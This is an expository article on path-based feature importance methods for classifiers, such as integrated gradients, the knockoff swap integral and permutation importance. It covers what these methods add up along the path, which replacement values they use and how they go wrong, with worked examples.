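# Measuring Feature Importance by Moving Features Along a Path Toward Replacement Values

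## What a path-based importance score is

A classifier takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns a class, such as ill or healthy. A feature importance score measures how much one feature matters to the classifier. Path-based methods compute this score by shifting the feature's value in small steps toward another value, recording the classifier's output or accuracy at each step, and adding up the changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presented the best-known path-based method, integrated gradients (IG). *Knockoffs for the Mass* (Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) later presented another, the swap integral.

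Suppose a classifier predicts diabetes from waist circumference and body mass index (BMI). If we plot waist circumference on the horizontal axis and BMI on the vertical axis, each person is a point. The classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for every point and predicts diabetes where the score is above 0.5. The decision boundary is the line where the score equals 0.5. The gradient at a point is a pair of slopes that measure how fast the score rises as either waist circumference or BMI increases slightly while the other stays fixed.

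Real people with large waists tend to have high BMIs, so the points on the sheet crowd into a diagonal band and leave two corners nearly empty. That band is the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. The classifier will still return a score for a point in an empty corner, but it never trained on anything similar, and Gimenez and colleagues warn that its predictions there may be arbitrary. This matters for any method that moves features, because moving a point sideways, which changes waist but not BMI, takes it out of the band fairly quickly.

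### Why the slope at the input is not enough

The cheapest importance score is the gradient at the input itself. For a linear model this works well, since the slope is just the feature's coefficient and is the same everywhere. Neural networks bend, and Sundararajan and colleagues show the trouble with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In this example, a network using one has an output that equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. Moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the feature matters, but the gradient at 2 is zero. If the predicted class changes at an output of one half, the change happens at x = 0.5, too far from the input for the gradient at 2 to reflect it. Adding up the gradient along the whole path from 0 to 2 accounts for the full change in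 output. The gradient is 1 for the first unit of distance and 0 for the second, so the total is 1, exactly the rise in the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, had already found flat stretches in a real network, a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs, scaled the brightness of each from black up to normal, and tracked the score of the winning class. The score levelled off for all thirty, in most cases at about a fifth of normal brightness. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas did not change the prediction and raised its score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. They hypothesized that gradients go flat once the network has learned a feature well and the input is far from the decision boundary. If that is right, the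 informative part of the path is the part closer to the boundary.

The slope at the input can also overstate the change in the output. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, about one and a half times the actual increase.

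### Why one replacement is not enough either

Replacing a feature's value and measuring how much the output changes avoids the use of slopes, but it can miss changes that reverse between the two values. Suppose a classifier flags patients whose body temperature is below 35 °C or above 38 °C. If a patient's temperature is 39 °C and the replacement value is 34 °C, the classifier flags both, so comparing the two outputs shows no effect even though the prediction flips twice in between.

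Going step by step reveals those flips, but whether the score reflects them depends on what one adds up. The sum of signed slopes is again zero, because the output falls at one boundary and rises by the same amount at the other. If one adds up lost accuracy instead, and the patient does need attention, the flips count because the classifier is wrong at every step in the normal range. Gimenez and colleagues adopted path sums partly for a similar practical reason. On synthetic data, where they knew which features were relevant, full replacement did not always best separate relevant from irrelevant features.

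Some terms, then. The value toward which a feature moves is its replacement (the baseline, in work on IG). The displacement from the original value x to the replacement x̃ is the direction. The path position λ measures how far the feature has moved:

x(λ) = x + λ(x̃ − x)

At λ = 0 the feature has its original value, and at λ = 1 it has reached the replacement. In the one-input network from earlier, with x = 2 and x̃ = 0, the output stays flat until λ = 0.5, then begins to fall, and passes one half at λ = 0.75, which is a boundary crossing. The path can continue past the replacement. For example, λ = 1.5 puts the feature at −1. IG uses the path from λ = 0 to λ = 1, while Gimenez and colleagues run their sums up to λ = 10.

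Papers on IG number the path in the opposite direction from the swap integral, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The symbol x also stands for all the features in IG but for a single feature in the swap integral. IG moves every feature at once, for instance all the pixels of a photograph toward black, and then divides the total among them, while the swap integral moves one feature at a time and leaves the rest where they are.

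### Scores for one prediction and scores for a dataset

IG produces local scores, which explain a single prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In their printed example, the high scores fall on a few pixels that seem to be lesions. A doctor looking at one patient wants this kind of answer. Computing the scores requires the network's output but not the true diagnosis.

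A global score describes a feature's role across a whole dataset. The classic one is permutation importance, from Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001). Breiman shuffled one column of the data, so that each case received some other case's value, and measured how much the error rate rose on cases that the trees had not trained on. One dataset held the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, with party as the label. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that used only that vote had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all sixteen. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, write the same quantity as a difference between two average losses, where the loss L is a penalty for a bad prediction, Y is the true label, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ stands for all the others:

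importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

In path terms, this is a single measurement at λ = 1, with a shuffled column as the replacement. The swap integral is also global, and it needs true labels because it is computed from accuracy.

Averaging local scores gives global ones, and Gimenez and colleagues do this with IG to compare it with their own method. A feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half can have an average signed score of zero, which is a reason to average magnitudes instead.

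### Two questions an importance score can answer

"Does this feature matter?" can mean that the model uses it, or that it carries information about the label which the other features lack. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, pin both down by defining when a feature does not matter. For the model, feature j is irrelevant if some function of the other features gives the same output for every possible input. For the data, it is irrelevant if it is independent of the label once the other features are known:

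Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ

The first definition does not refer to data. Gimenez and colleagues adopt the second, which does not refer to a model. In their example, they want to know whether smoking and cancer are associated even among people with the same demographics.

Taking the other features into account can make a feature relevant or irrelevant. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two independent coin flips and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them comes up heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the label, but once one is known, the other determines the label. If two columns are identical, however, a random forest will use both about equally and shuffling either one increases the error, yet neither adds information to the other. By the second definition both are irrelevant, however well they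 predict. Breiman found a milder case in a diabetes dataset. Variable 8 had the second-highest permutation importance, behind variable 2, but adding it to a forest that used only variable 2 reduced the error from 29.7% to just 29.4%. Adding variable 6 instead, which ranked third, reduced the error to 26.4%.

A model can also respond to a feature that has nothing to do with the label. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, the label is random noise, the second feature is an exact copy of the first, and the model predicts their difference. On real data that difference is always zero. Shuffling the first feature breaks the match and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so the importance score is 2. All of that score comes from inputs off the data manifold, where the two features differ. Whether the model "uses" the feature depends on whether one cares about inputs that never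 occur.

An accurate model may ignore a feature that another, equally accurate model relies on heavily, so a score of zero from one trained classifier is weak evidence that the feature is uninformative. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore propose reporting the range of a feature's importance over all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model.

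Which question to ask depends on the use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responds to, with a biologist looking for genes that influence how a cancer responds to a drug, who cares little about any particular model. The paper tests two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting credit. One version breaks the correlations between features and the other preserves them. The version that breaks correlations did much better at identifying which features a loan applicant should change to lower the predicted risk of default. The version that preserves them recovered more of the relevant genes when a simulated drug response depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. It also gave credit to BMI in a mortality model that did not use BMI as an input, because BMI correlates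 with features that the model did use. This sense of "true to the data" is looser than the conditional definition above, because it shares credit among correlated features, while the conditional definition gives no credit to a feature that the others make redundant.

### Where the methods come from

IG comes from the cost-sharing problem in economics, which is how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants whose demands drive it. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 solution amounts to scaling all the demands up together from zero and charging each participant the marginal cost of their own demand along the way. Sun and Sundararajan applied the idea to explaining a change in any known function, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* applied it to neural networks under the name integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*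 (2023) describes IG as imported from the Aumann-Shapley method, and the formulas are the same. The swap integral comes from Breiman's shuffled columns. Gimenez and colleagues still measured lost accuracy, but they replaced the shuffled column with a knockoff, a synthetic copy of the feature that is made without looking at the label and keeps the feature's correlations with the other features. They then measured along a path instead of at one point.

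### The choices ahead

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and a very small model bears them out. Let the output be x₁ times x₂ and the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the replacement, IG gives each feature a score of one half. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Neither answer is a mistake, since they compare the input with different things. Someone who wants to use a path-based score has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

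1. What to add up: slopes of the output, or accuracy lost, and up to which path position.
2. Which replacement to move toward, and whether the inputs on the way still look like real data.
3. Whether to aim for the nearest decision boundary instead of a replacement fixed in advance.
4. What route to take when several features move together.
5. How many steps to use, and how to check that the sum has come out right.
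6. Where to draw the line between features to keep and features to drop, if the aim is selection, and how many false picks to tolerate.
7. How to test whether one direction or route does better than another.

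## Deciding what to add up along the path

As a feature moves toward its replacement, a practitioner can track the classifier's output for one case or its accuracy over a dataset with known labels. IG adds up slopes of the output, and the swap integral adds up lost accuracy. This choice affects how much crossing a decision boundary counts and, when a feature moves alone, whether the path affects the total.

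### Adding slopes

Write F for the output, x for the input and x̃ for the replacement, where x and x̃ are full lists of feature values. Sundararajan and colleagues define the IG score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for feature i on the straight line from the replacement (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), so α equals 1 − λ. Multiplying this average by the distance the feature travels gives the feature's score, which is an amount of output. On each short step, the output changes by slope times movement, summed over all features, so the scores for the whole path add up to F(x) − F(x̃), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as in estimating insurance premiums, and not just to pick a class.

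Suppose the input and the replacement differ in only one feature. The other features do not move, so they score zero, and the moving feature gets the whole difference F(x) − F(x̃). Subtracting the two outputs directly gives the same number without a path. This is why the one-input network scored 1 and the patient with the abnormal temperature scored 0, regardless of how the output changed along the path.

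The path in integrated gradients matters only because many features move at once. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) show in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that when both ends are fixed, changing the path's shape can shift credit from some features to others but cannot change the total. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, every path credits each feature with the change in its own function between the two ends. The path therefore helps to divide credit among features that interact, but not to find out whether one feature has an effect when moved alone.

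Adding up slopes also gives every crossing the same weight, wherever on the path it happens. This is easiest to see in a well-trained classifier. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small network to tell apart two half-moon-shaped clouds of points, and its output was nearly flat except at the decision boundary. For such a network, the sum of the slopes is roughly the sum of the jumps in output at the crossings, so a jump up at one crossing cancels an equal jump down at another.

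### Adding lost accuracy

Gimenez and colleagues make a knockoff of each of the d features and train one classifier on all 2d columns side by side. Then they move one column at a time, for every case in the dataset at once. An original column j moves toward its knockoff by the formula for x(λ), now applied to a whole column:

Xⱼ(λ) = Xⱼ + λ(X̃ⱼ − Xⱼ)

The same formula, with the two columns swapped, moves the knockoff column toward the original. The classifier stays fixed throughout, so each path position requires one round of predictions and no retraining.

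Let Lⱼ(λ) be the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy with column j at position λ. The area under this curve is

Sⱼ = ∫₀^Λ Lⱼ(λ) dλ, with Λ = 10

The knockoff column has its own area, S̃ⱼ, and the feature's final score is Wⱼ = Sⱼ − S̃ⱼ. The knockoff serves as a control because it contains no information about the label beyond what the original columns provide, so the accuracy lost by moving it indicates how much would be lost by moving an irrelevant column. This method is called the swap integral. The permutation integral uses the same formulas but moves each column toward a shuffled copy of itself.

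If the classifier gets a case right until λ = 3 and wrong from there on, that case adds 7 to the area before averaging over the dataset. If it gets a case wrong at first and right from λ = 3 on, the case subtracts 7. The area is therefore the average length of path over which moving the column has turned a correct prediction wrong, minus the average length over which it has turned a wrong one correct. A change from one wrong class to another adds nothing, which matters in problems with many classes, such as the ten-class simulation that Gimenez and colleagues use to illustrate their curves.

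### Why early crossings count more

Take a single curve L(λ) and suppose that accuracy falls by δ at position λ* and stays down. The curve is zero before λ* and δ after it, so the area is a rectangle:

area = δ(Λ − λ*)

The earlier the fall, the wider the rectangle. Several falls add up in the same way, with a negative δ wherever accuracy recovers. For a smooth curve, integration by parts gives the general version, using the fact that L(0) = 0:

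∫₀^Λ L(λ) dλ = ∫₀^Λ (Λ − λ) (dL/dλ) dλ

The area is therefore also a sum of slopes, but slopes of the accuracy curve, each weighted by the length of path remaining. Without the weights, the sum would be L(Λ), the loss at the far end, and would not depend on the curve between the endpoints.

Three made-up features show how much the weight can matter. Moving feature A lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points at λ = 0.5. Moving feature B has no effect until λ = 8, when accuracy drops by 60 points. Moving feature C lowers accuracy by 40 points at λ = 0.2, but the classifier regains them at λ = 0.9.

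| Feature | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 10 | Area up to Λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 × 9.5 = 2.85 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 2 = 1.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

Plain replacement, which measures the loss at λ = 1, detects only A. The loss at λ = 10 ranks B first because of a crossing eight times as far out as the replacement. The area ranks A first and is the only one of these measures that gives C a nonzero score. C's score is small, though, because an early crossing produces a large area only if the accuracy stays lost, and C's loss lasted for only 0.7 of a path of length 10.

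Whether a crossing counts as "early" also depends on the displacement, which differs from case to case, because λ counts multiples of it. Suppose a person has a waist of 90 cm and the classifier's prediction flips at 99 cm. If the knockoff value is 96 cm, the crossing comes at λ = 1.5. If it is 90.6 cm, the crossing comes at λ = 15, after the adding up has stopped. If it is 84 cm, the feature moves the other way and never reaches 99 cm. The boundary is 9 cm away in all three cases. The area therefore partly measures how far the knockoffs lie from the originals, and they lie close when the other features nearly determine the one that is moving.

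### The order of travel

If we add up slopes, reversing the path only changes the sign of each score, because the slope at each point stays the same and each movement changes sign. The opposite numbering in papers on IG is therefore harmless.

The order matters for areas. Suppose we measure the output instead of the accuracy as one feature moves along a path from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and the output jumps by δ at λ*. If we start from the original value, the output differs from its starting value by δover the remaining 1 − λ* of the path, so the area is δ(1 − λ*). If we start from the replacement value and again count the jump as positive, the area is δλ*. The two areas add up to δ, the difference between the endpoints, so averaging over both orders would give δ/2 wherever the jump occurred.

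When the input to the one-input network moves from 2 to 0, the output stays at 1 for the first half of the path and then falls steadily to 0, so it averages 0.75. The average change is therefore 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 measured from the output at the original value, and 0.75 measured from the output at the replacement. Measuring from the original value, as the swap integral does, suits a user who wants to know how soon the actual prediction changes. Moving the knockoff column toward the original does not reverse this path, because the knockoff is a different input to the classifier.

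In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) get the same area by averaging IG over many replacements spread evenly along the line between a first replacement and the input. They prove that this average equals a single integral in which the slope at α has weight α, and the scores sum to the output at the input minus the mean output along the path. For a feature moved alone, this difference equals the area measured from the original value, calculated above as 0.25.

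The result suggests reading the swap integral as an average. Dividing a column's area by Λ gives the column's average loss over all replacement values between the original and the far end of the path. A crossing that lasts to the end of the path affects 95% of those values if it occurs at λ = 0.5 and 20% if it occurs at λ = 8.

Kamalov and colleagues also present their weighting as a way to reduce noise. If the slopes carry independent random errors along the path, weighting them by α cuts the variance of a score to a third. But the weighting also halves the score when the true slope is constant, as in the linear function they test, so the random error is about 15% larger relative to the score. The weighting can improve on plain IG only where the informative slopes are concentrated near the input.

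### Other weightings of the slopes

A more general version lets the user choose the weight. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, insert a function g(α) into the IG formula:

(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ g(α) ∂F(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dα

Setting g = 1 gives IG. For a network that grades dementia from brain scans, they chose g = e^α, so a slope at the input counts about 2.7 times as much as one at the replacement. They judged the heat maps by eye and did not compare them numerically with IG's, so the experiment does not show that the weighting helped.

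It may not help on ordinary photographs, where the output often levels off long before the path from black reaches the input. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) cut the path where the output reached 90% of its final value and computed scores for each part. The scores from the flat part looked much noisier, but they resembled the full IG scores more closely than the scores from the steep part did.

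The flat part of the path can fill the heat map even though it accounts for only about a tenth of the change in output, because completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Individual pixels can have large positive and negative slopes that cancel in the sum but still appear in the heat map. Salek and Enguehard point to the same kind of cancellation in their half-moon example, where a large positive score for one coordinate can offset a large negative score for the other. A weight that grows toward the input magnifies the flat part of the path.

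Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each slope by the rate at which the output changes at that point on the path, which amounts to using the weight g = dF/dα. For one photograph, the output rose from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path from black, so slopes from that stretch dominate the scores. They tested the method by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how fast the network's confidence dropped, where a lower result is better. For one network, the weighting alone lowered the result from 0.167 to 0.135, and placing more of the steps in the steep stretch lowered it further, to 0.110.

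For a feature moved alone, this score is the integral of (dF/dα)². Squaring removes the sign, so the patient whose temperature passes two boundaries no longer scores zero. Reversing the path or moving a crossing to another position doesn't change the score, but it does depend on how abruptly the output changes. A steady rise from 0 to 1 over the whole path scores 1, while the same rise within a tenth of the path scores 10. Two features with equal effects on the output can therefore have scores that differ tenfold because the classifier's boundary is sharper for one of them.

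### When reweighting costs completeness

Changing the weights along the path generally breaks completeness. With a weight g(α), the scores miss the total F(x) − F(x̃) by

∫₀¹ (1 − g(α)) (dF/dα) dα

Barring a coincidence, this is zero only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. Kamalov and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting gives up completeness. Walker and colleagues state that theirs keeps it as long as the output never falls along the path, but this fails when the output is x² and x goes from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, while x's score is the integral of (2α)², which is 4/3. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor would restore the sum without changing their order.

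Completeness still holds if the reweighting is done across features, separately at each step. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes a family of methods that split each small change in output among the features, in shares that sum to one. IG makes the shares proportional to the slopes, at least when all features travel equally far. IDGI (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) makes them proportional to the squared slopes.

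Suppose the output rises by 0.1 on a step where two features have slopes of 3 and −1. IG gives them 0.15 and −0.05, and IDGI gives them 0.09 and 0.01. Both pairs sum to 0.1, but IDGI squares the slopes, which removes the negative score and the kind of cancellation that makes heat maps noisy. Myana and colleagues use a smoother rule, in which a feature's share grows with the exponential of its squared slope. Every share is then positive, so even a feature that doesn't affect the output gets a little credit. When only one feature moves, IG gives it the whole change, but IDGI and the smoother rule can give part of that change to features that didn't move, because their shares depend only on the slopes.

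The swap integral moves features one at a time, so their losses are not shares of a common total and completeness does not apply. Deciding which features to keep only requires comparing their losses.

### What justifies favouring early crossings

Gimenez and colleagues want to find the decision boundaries that lie within the data manifold, because those are likely to involve relevant features. An input with one column swapped for its knockoff still looks like real data, so the path is on the manifold at λ = 1, even if it leaves briefly on the way. Far beyond λ = 1, it leaves permanently. At λ = 10, for example, a column of zeros and ones contains values of 10 and −9. A boundary crossing that far out may reflect only how the classifier extrapolates, so it makes sense to give it less weight.

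The actual weights fit this reasoning only loosely. The weight Λ − λ falls only from 10 to 9 between λ = 0 and λ = 1, and is still 5 for a crossing at λ = 5. If losses of equal size were spread evenly over the path, 81% of the area would come from crossings beyond the knockoff at λ = 1. As a result, made-up feature C, which has two large crossings before λ = 1, scores less than a quarter of what feature B gets for one crossing at λ = 8.

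The stretch of the path up to λ = 1 can't account for much of the difference between the swap integral and a plain swap. If no case crosses a boundary after λ = 1, the loss stays at L(1) for the remaining nine units of path, and the area is nine times the plain swap loss plus a small contribution from the first unit. Both methods would then rank features in nearly the same order. Gimenez and colleagues found the integral considerably better at identifying relevant features on synthetic data, so most of the improvement probably comes from the part of the path beyond the knockoff, where λ > 1.

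One possible explanation is that a single displacement is often too short to reach a boundary, as with the waist whose knockoff was 0.6 cm away, while a longer displacement reveals features to which the classifier does respond. The subtraction may also make the far part of the path safer to include than it looks, because if strange inputs reduce accuracy whichever column moves, the original and its knockoff lose about the same amount and the losses cancel.

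The shape of the loss curves matters too. Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara (2026), in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs*, used the swap integral to work out from noisy data which terms belong in a physical equation. They used a linear model, measured squared error instead of lost accuracy, and integrated up to Λ = 5 in steps of 0.5. On all five test systems, the integral and the plain swap selected the same numbers of correct and incorrect terms, but the integral took about 6 to 11 times as long.

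In a linear model, moving a column to position λ shifts each prediction by λ times a fixed amount, so the squared error grows roughly as λ². Every feature's curve then has the same shape, and its area up to Λ = 5 is about 42 times its value at λ = 1. Ranking features by area therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their values at λ = 1. Computing the whole path is worth the extra work only if the curves differ in shape, as they can when the model is nonlinear or when the loss counts how many predictions cross a decision boundary.

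### Where to stop

The upper limit Λ sets how strongly the area favours early crossings. With Λ = 5, a crossing at λ = 0.5 has 4.5 times the weight of one at λ = 4. With Λ = 15 the ratio is only 1.3. As Λ grows further the weights even out, and the order of the features approaches their order by loss at the far end. The three made-up features change places several times along the way:

| Λ | A | B | C | Order |
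|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.28 | C, A, B |
| 5 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.28 | A, C, B |
| 10 | 2.85 | 1.20 | 0.28 | A, B, C |
| 15 | 4.35 | 4.20 | 0.28 | A, B, C |
| 20 | 5.85 | 7.20 | 0.28 | B, A, C |

Gimenez and colleagues report that their experimental results with the swap integral do not change substantially for limits between 5 and 15, as one would expect if most of the crossings in their data came well before λ = 5. This supports their choice of 10, but the range starts far beyond the knockoff, so it doesn't show how the method would do with a limit of 1 or 2, where nearly all the inputs would still resemble real data. Checking the effect of the limit on a new dataset takes little computation, because a single run up to the largest limit also gives the areas for all the smaller ones.

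If the knockoffs are valid and the limit Λ is fixed in advance, the selection procedure that Gimenez and colleagues use controls the false discovery rate whatever importance score it uses. A poor choice of Λ therefore only lowers the procedure's power, so it misses relevant features.

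## Choosing the replacement value

A classifier that takes a waist measurement as input cannot run without one, so computing an importance score requires a replacement value to represent the feature's absence. This value determines what the input is compared with, how far the feature moves per unit of λ, and which inputs the classifier receives along the path. All the candidates below are chosen without looking for the decision boundary. The next section covers searching for a replacement that changes the predicted class.

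### Constants

The simplest replacement is one fixed value for every case, such as zero or the column's average. For photographs, IG users often choose a black image.

If the replacement value is a constant, IG gives a score of zero to any feature that already has that value. The score of feature i contains the factor xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, the distance the feature moves, so a black pixel scored against a black baseline gets zero however steep the slopes are. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the black parts of the animal score zero. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead.

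In medical data, zero can also have a meaning of its own. The same article gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero, even though it would be fatal. Other patients' scores are also hard to interpret, because they compare the patient with someone who is dying rather than someone whose blood sugar is unknown. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) look for baselines that make medical sense.

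For images, the replacement can also depend on the photograph. Replacing each pixel with whichever extreme value is farther from it removes the blind spot, but the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy contains less, but blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so the scores favour edges and fine texture. Random noise has small blind spots wherever it matches the photograph.

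### Real cases as replacements

Averaging over many replacements removes the blind spots. In expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, the replacements are cases from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂F(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ]

The method averages over training cases x̃ and over positions α spread evenly between 0 and 1. A black pixel now gets zero only from training images in which the same pixel is also black. The method needs more samples than IG, and therefore more computation, for its scores to come as close to completeness.

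Averaging the scores from separate training cases can give a different result from using the average case as the replacement. Suppose the output is x², the input is 0, and the two training cases are −1 and 1. The average case is 0, so the feature doesn't move and scores zero. Scored against each training case separately, the feature gets −1 both times, so its average score is −1. This correctly shows that the output is lower at 0 than at either training case.

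Both ends of these paths are real inputs, but the points in between may not be realistic. In the waist and BMI example, a straight line between two people stays inside the diagonal band because both measurements change together. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, unlike anything in the training data.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, objects to using the whole training set, or a random sample of it, as the reference. The reference should depend on the question being asked. To explain why a model gives a particular output rather than its neutral, unconditional prediction, Hentschel argues for using observed data whose predictions are close to the neutral one. The argument concerns Shapley values but applies equally to expected gradients, which also average over a reference population.

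Suppose a bank's model gives half of its applicants a risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, and we want to explain a prediction of 0.7. If the paths start from the whole population, the prediction rises by 0.6 along half of them and falls by 0.2 along the other half. The scores sum to the average change, 0.2, but they mix reasons the risk is above 0.1 with reasons it is below 0.9. If every path started from an applicant with a risk of 0.5, the prediction would rise by 0.2 along each one, and the scores would explain only why the risk is above 0.5. But this bank has no such applicants, and a confident classifier may give few real cases a prediction near its neutral value.

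### Shuffled columns and the inputs they create

For scores that describe a whole dataset, the traditional replacement is Breiman's shuffled column. Each shuffled value is realistic on its own but may be unrealistic in combination with the case's other values. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record sex makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

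They tested how correlation affects shuffling's importance rankings in a simulation with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x₁ and x₂ could be correlated. They generated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases and trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network on each. When x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, shuffling ranked the features by weight for all three models. When their correlation was 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear model's ranking did not change.

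The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on a label that depended only on x₁, with x₂ as an irrelevant feature correlated with x₁ at 0.9. Inside the diagonal band, the forest's predictions followed x₁. In the empty corners, a tree can only reuse the labels of training cases from one end of the band or the other. Some trees used cases with a similar x₂ but a very different x₁, which made the forest's predictions there depend on x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into those corners, so the irrelevant feature gets a positive score. A hundred neural networks trained on such data disagreed more the farther a case was from the band, so their predictions in the corners depended partly on chance.

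The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), gives the remedy in its subtitle: variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can be a model of the features, which supplies realistic replacements, or a second predictive model trained without the feature's information. Hooker and Mentch tried several versions of both in the ten-feature simulation. Their rankings agreed, and every version gave x₁ and x₂ less importance when the two were correlated. On real hourly bicycle rental data, temperature looked important when they shuffled it and quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling.

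An irrelevant feature can also get a positive score in a linear model if the model's weights contain estimation errors. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) proves this. As a made-up example, suppose the label is x₁ plus noise, but the fitted model is 0.91x₁ + 0.10x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. On unshuffled data, the two weight errors add only 0.0019 to the mean squared error, because x₂ mostly makes up for the missing 0.09 of x₁. Shuffling x₂ breaks its correlation with x₁ and raises the added error to 0.0181, so x₂ gets a score of 0.0162. A larger test set doesn't help, because the error is in the trained model. A replacement that kept the correlation with x₁ would leave the added error at 0.0019 and correctly give x₂ a score of zero.

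When a knockoff serves as the control, shuffling can cause the opposite mistake, which is to miss a relevant feature. Gimenez and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on a single relevant feature and its knockoff. Shuffling the original feature moves a point across a decision boundary, and the prediction becomes wrong, as it should. Shuffling the knockoff doesn't change the true label, but it moves the point to a region where the network never trained, and the prediction there is wrong as well. Both features get high scores, so the difference between them is too small for the procedure to detect the relevant one.

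### Shuffling only what the other features cannot predict

Conditional permutation repairs shuffling by splitting a feature into two parts. Chamma and colleagues first predict the feature from all the others, for instance with a random forest, and then shuffle only the prediction errors:

x̃ⱼ = (prediction of xⱼ from the other features) + (another case's prediction error)

The method therefore gives a person with a high BMI a large waist measurement, though not exactly their own. It assumes that one person's prediction error is plausible for another, which is false if, for example, waist size varies more among heavy people than among light ones.

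Chamma and colleagues compared plain shuffling with conditional permutation on simulated data with 300 cases and 100 features, arranged in ten groups of correlated features. Both methods ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones about equally well. But as the correlation rose, plain shuffling declared irrelevant features significant more often than the intended 5% of the time, while conditional permutation kept to that rate. In that experiment, the unrealistic inputs affected the significance decisions much more than the ranking. On data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical study, plain shuffling flagged 66 brain measurements as important for predicting age, and conditional permutation rejected 16 of them. Nobody knows which of those measurements are truly important, but the result is consistent with the simulations.

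### What makes a column a knockoff

Knockoffs have to meet a stricter standard, which Gimenez and colleagues state as two conditions in terms of the original features X, their knockoffs X̃ and the label Y.

1. Once the originals are known, the knockoffs carry no information about the label: X̃ ⊥ Y | X. Generating the knockoffs without looking at the label guarantees this.
2. Exchanging any set of originals with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2d columns unchanged.

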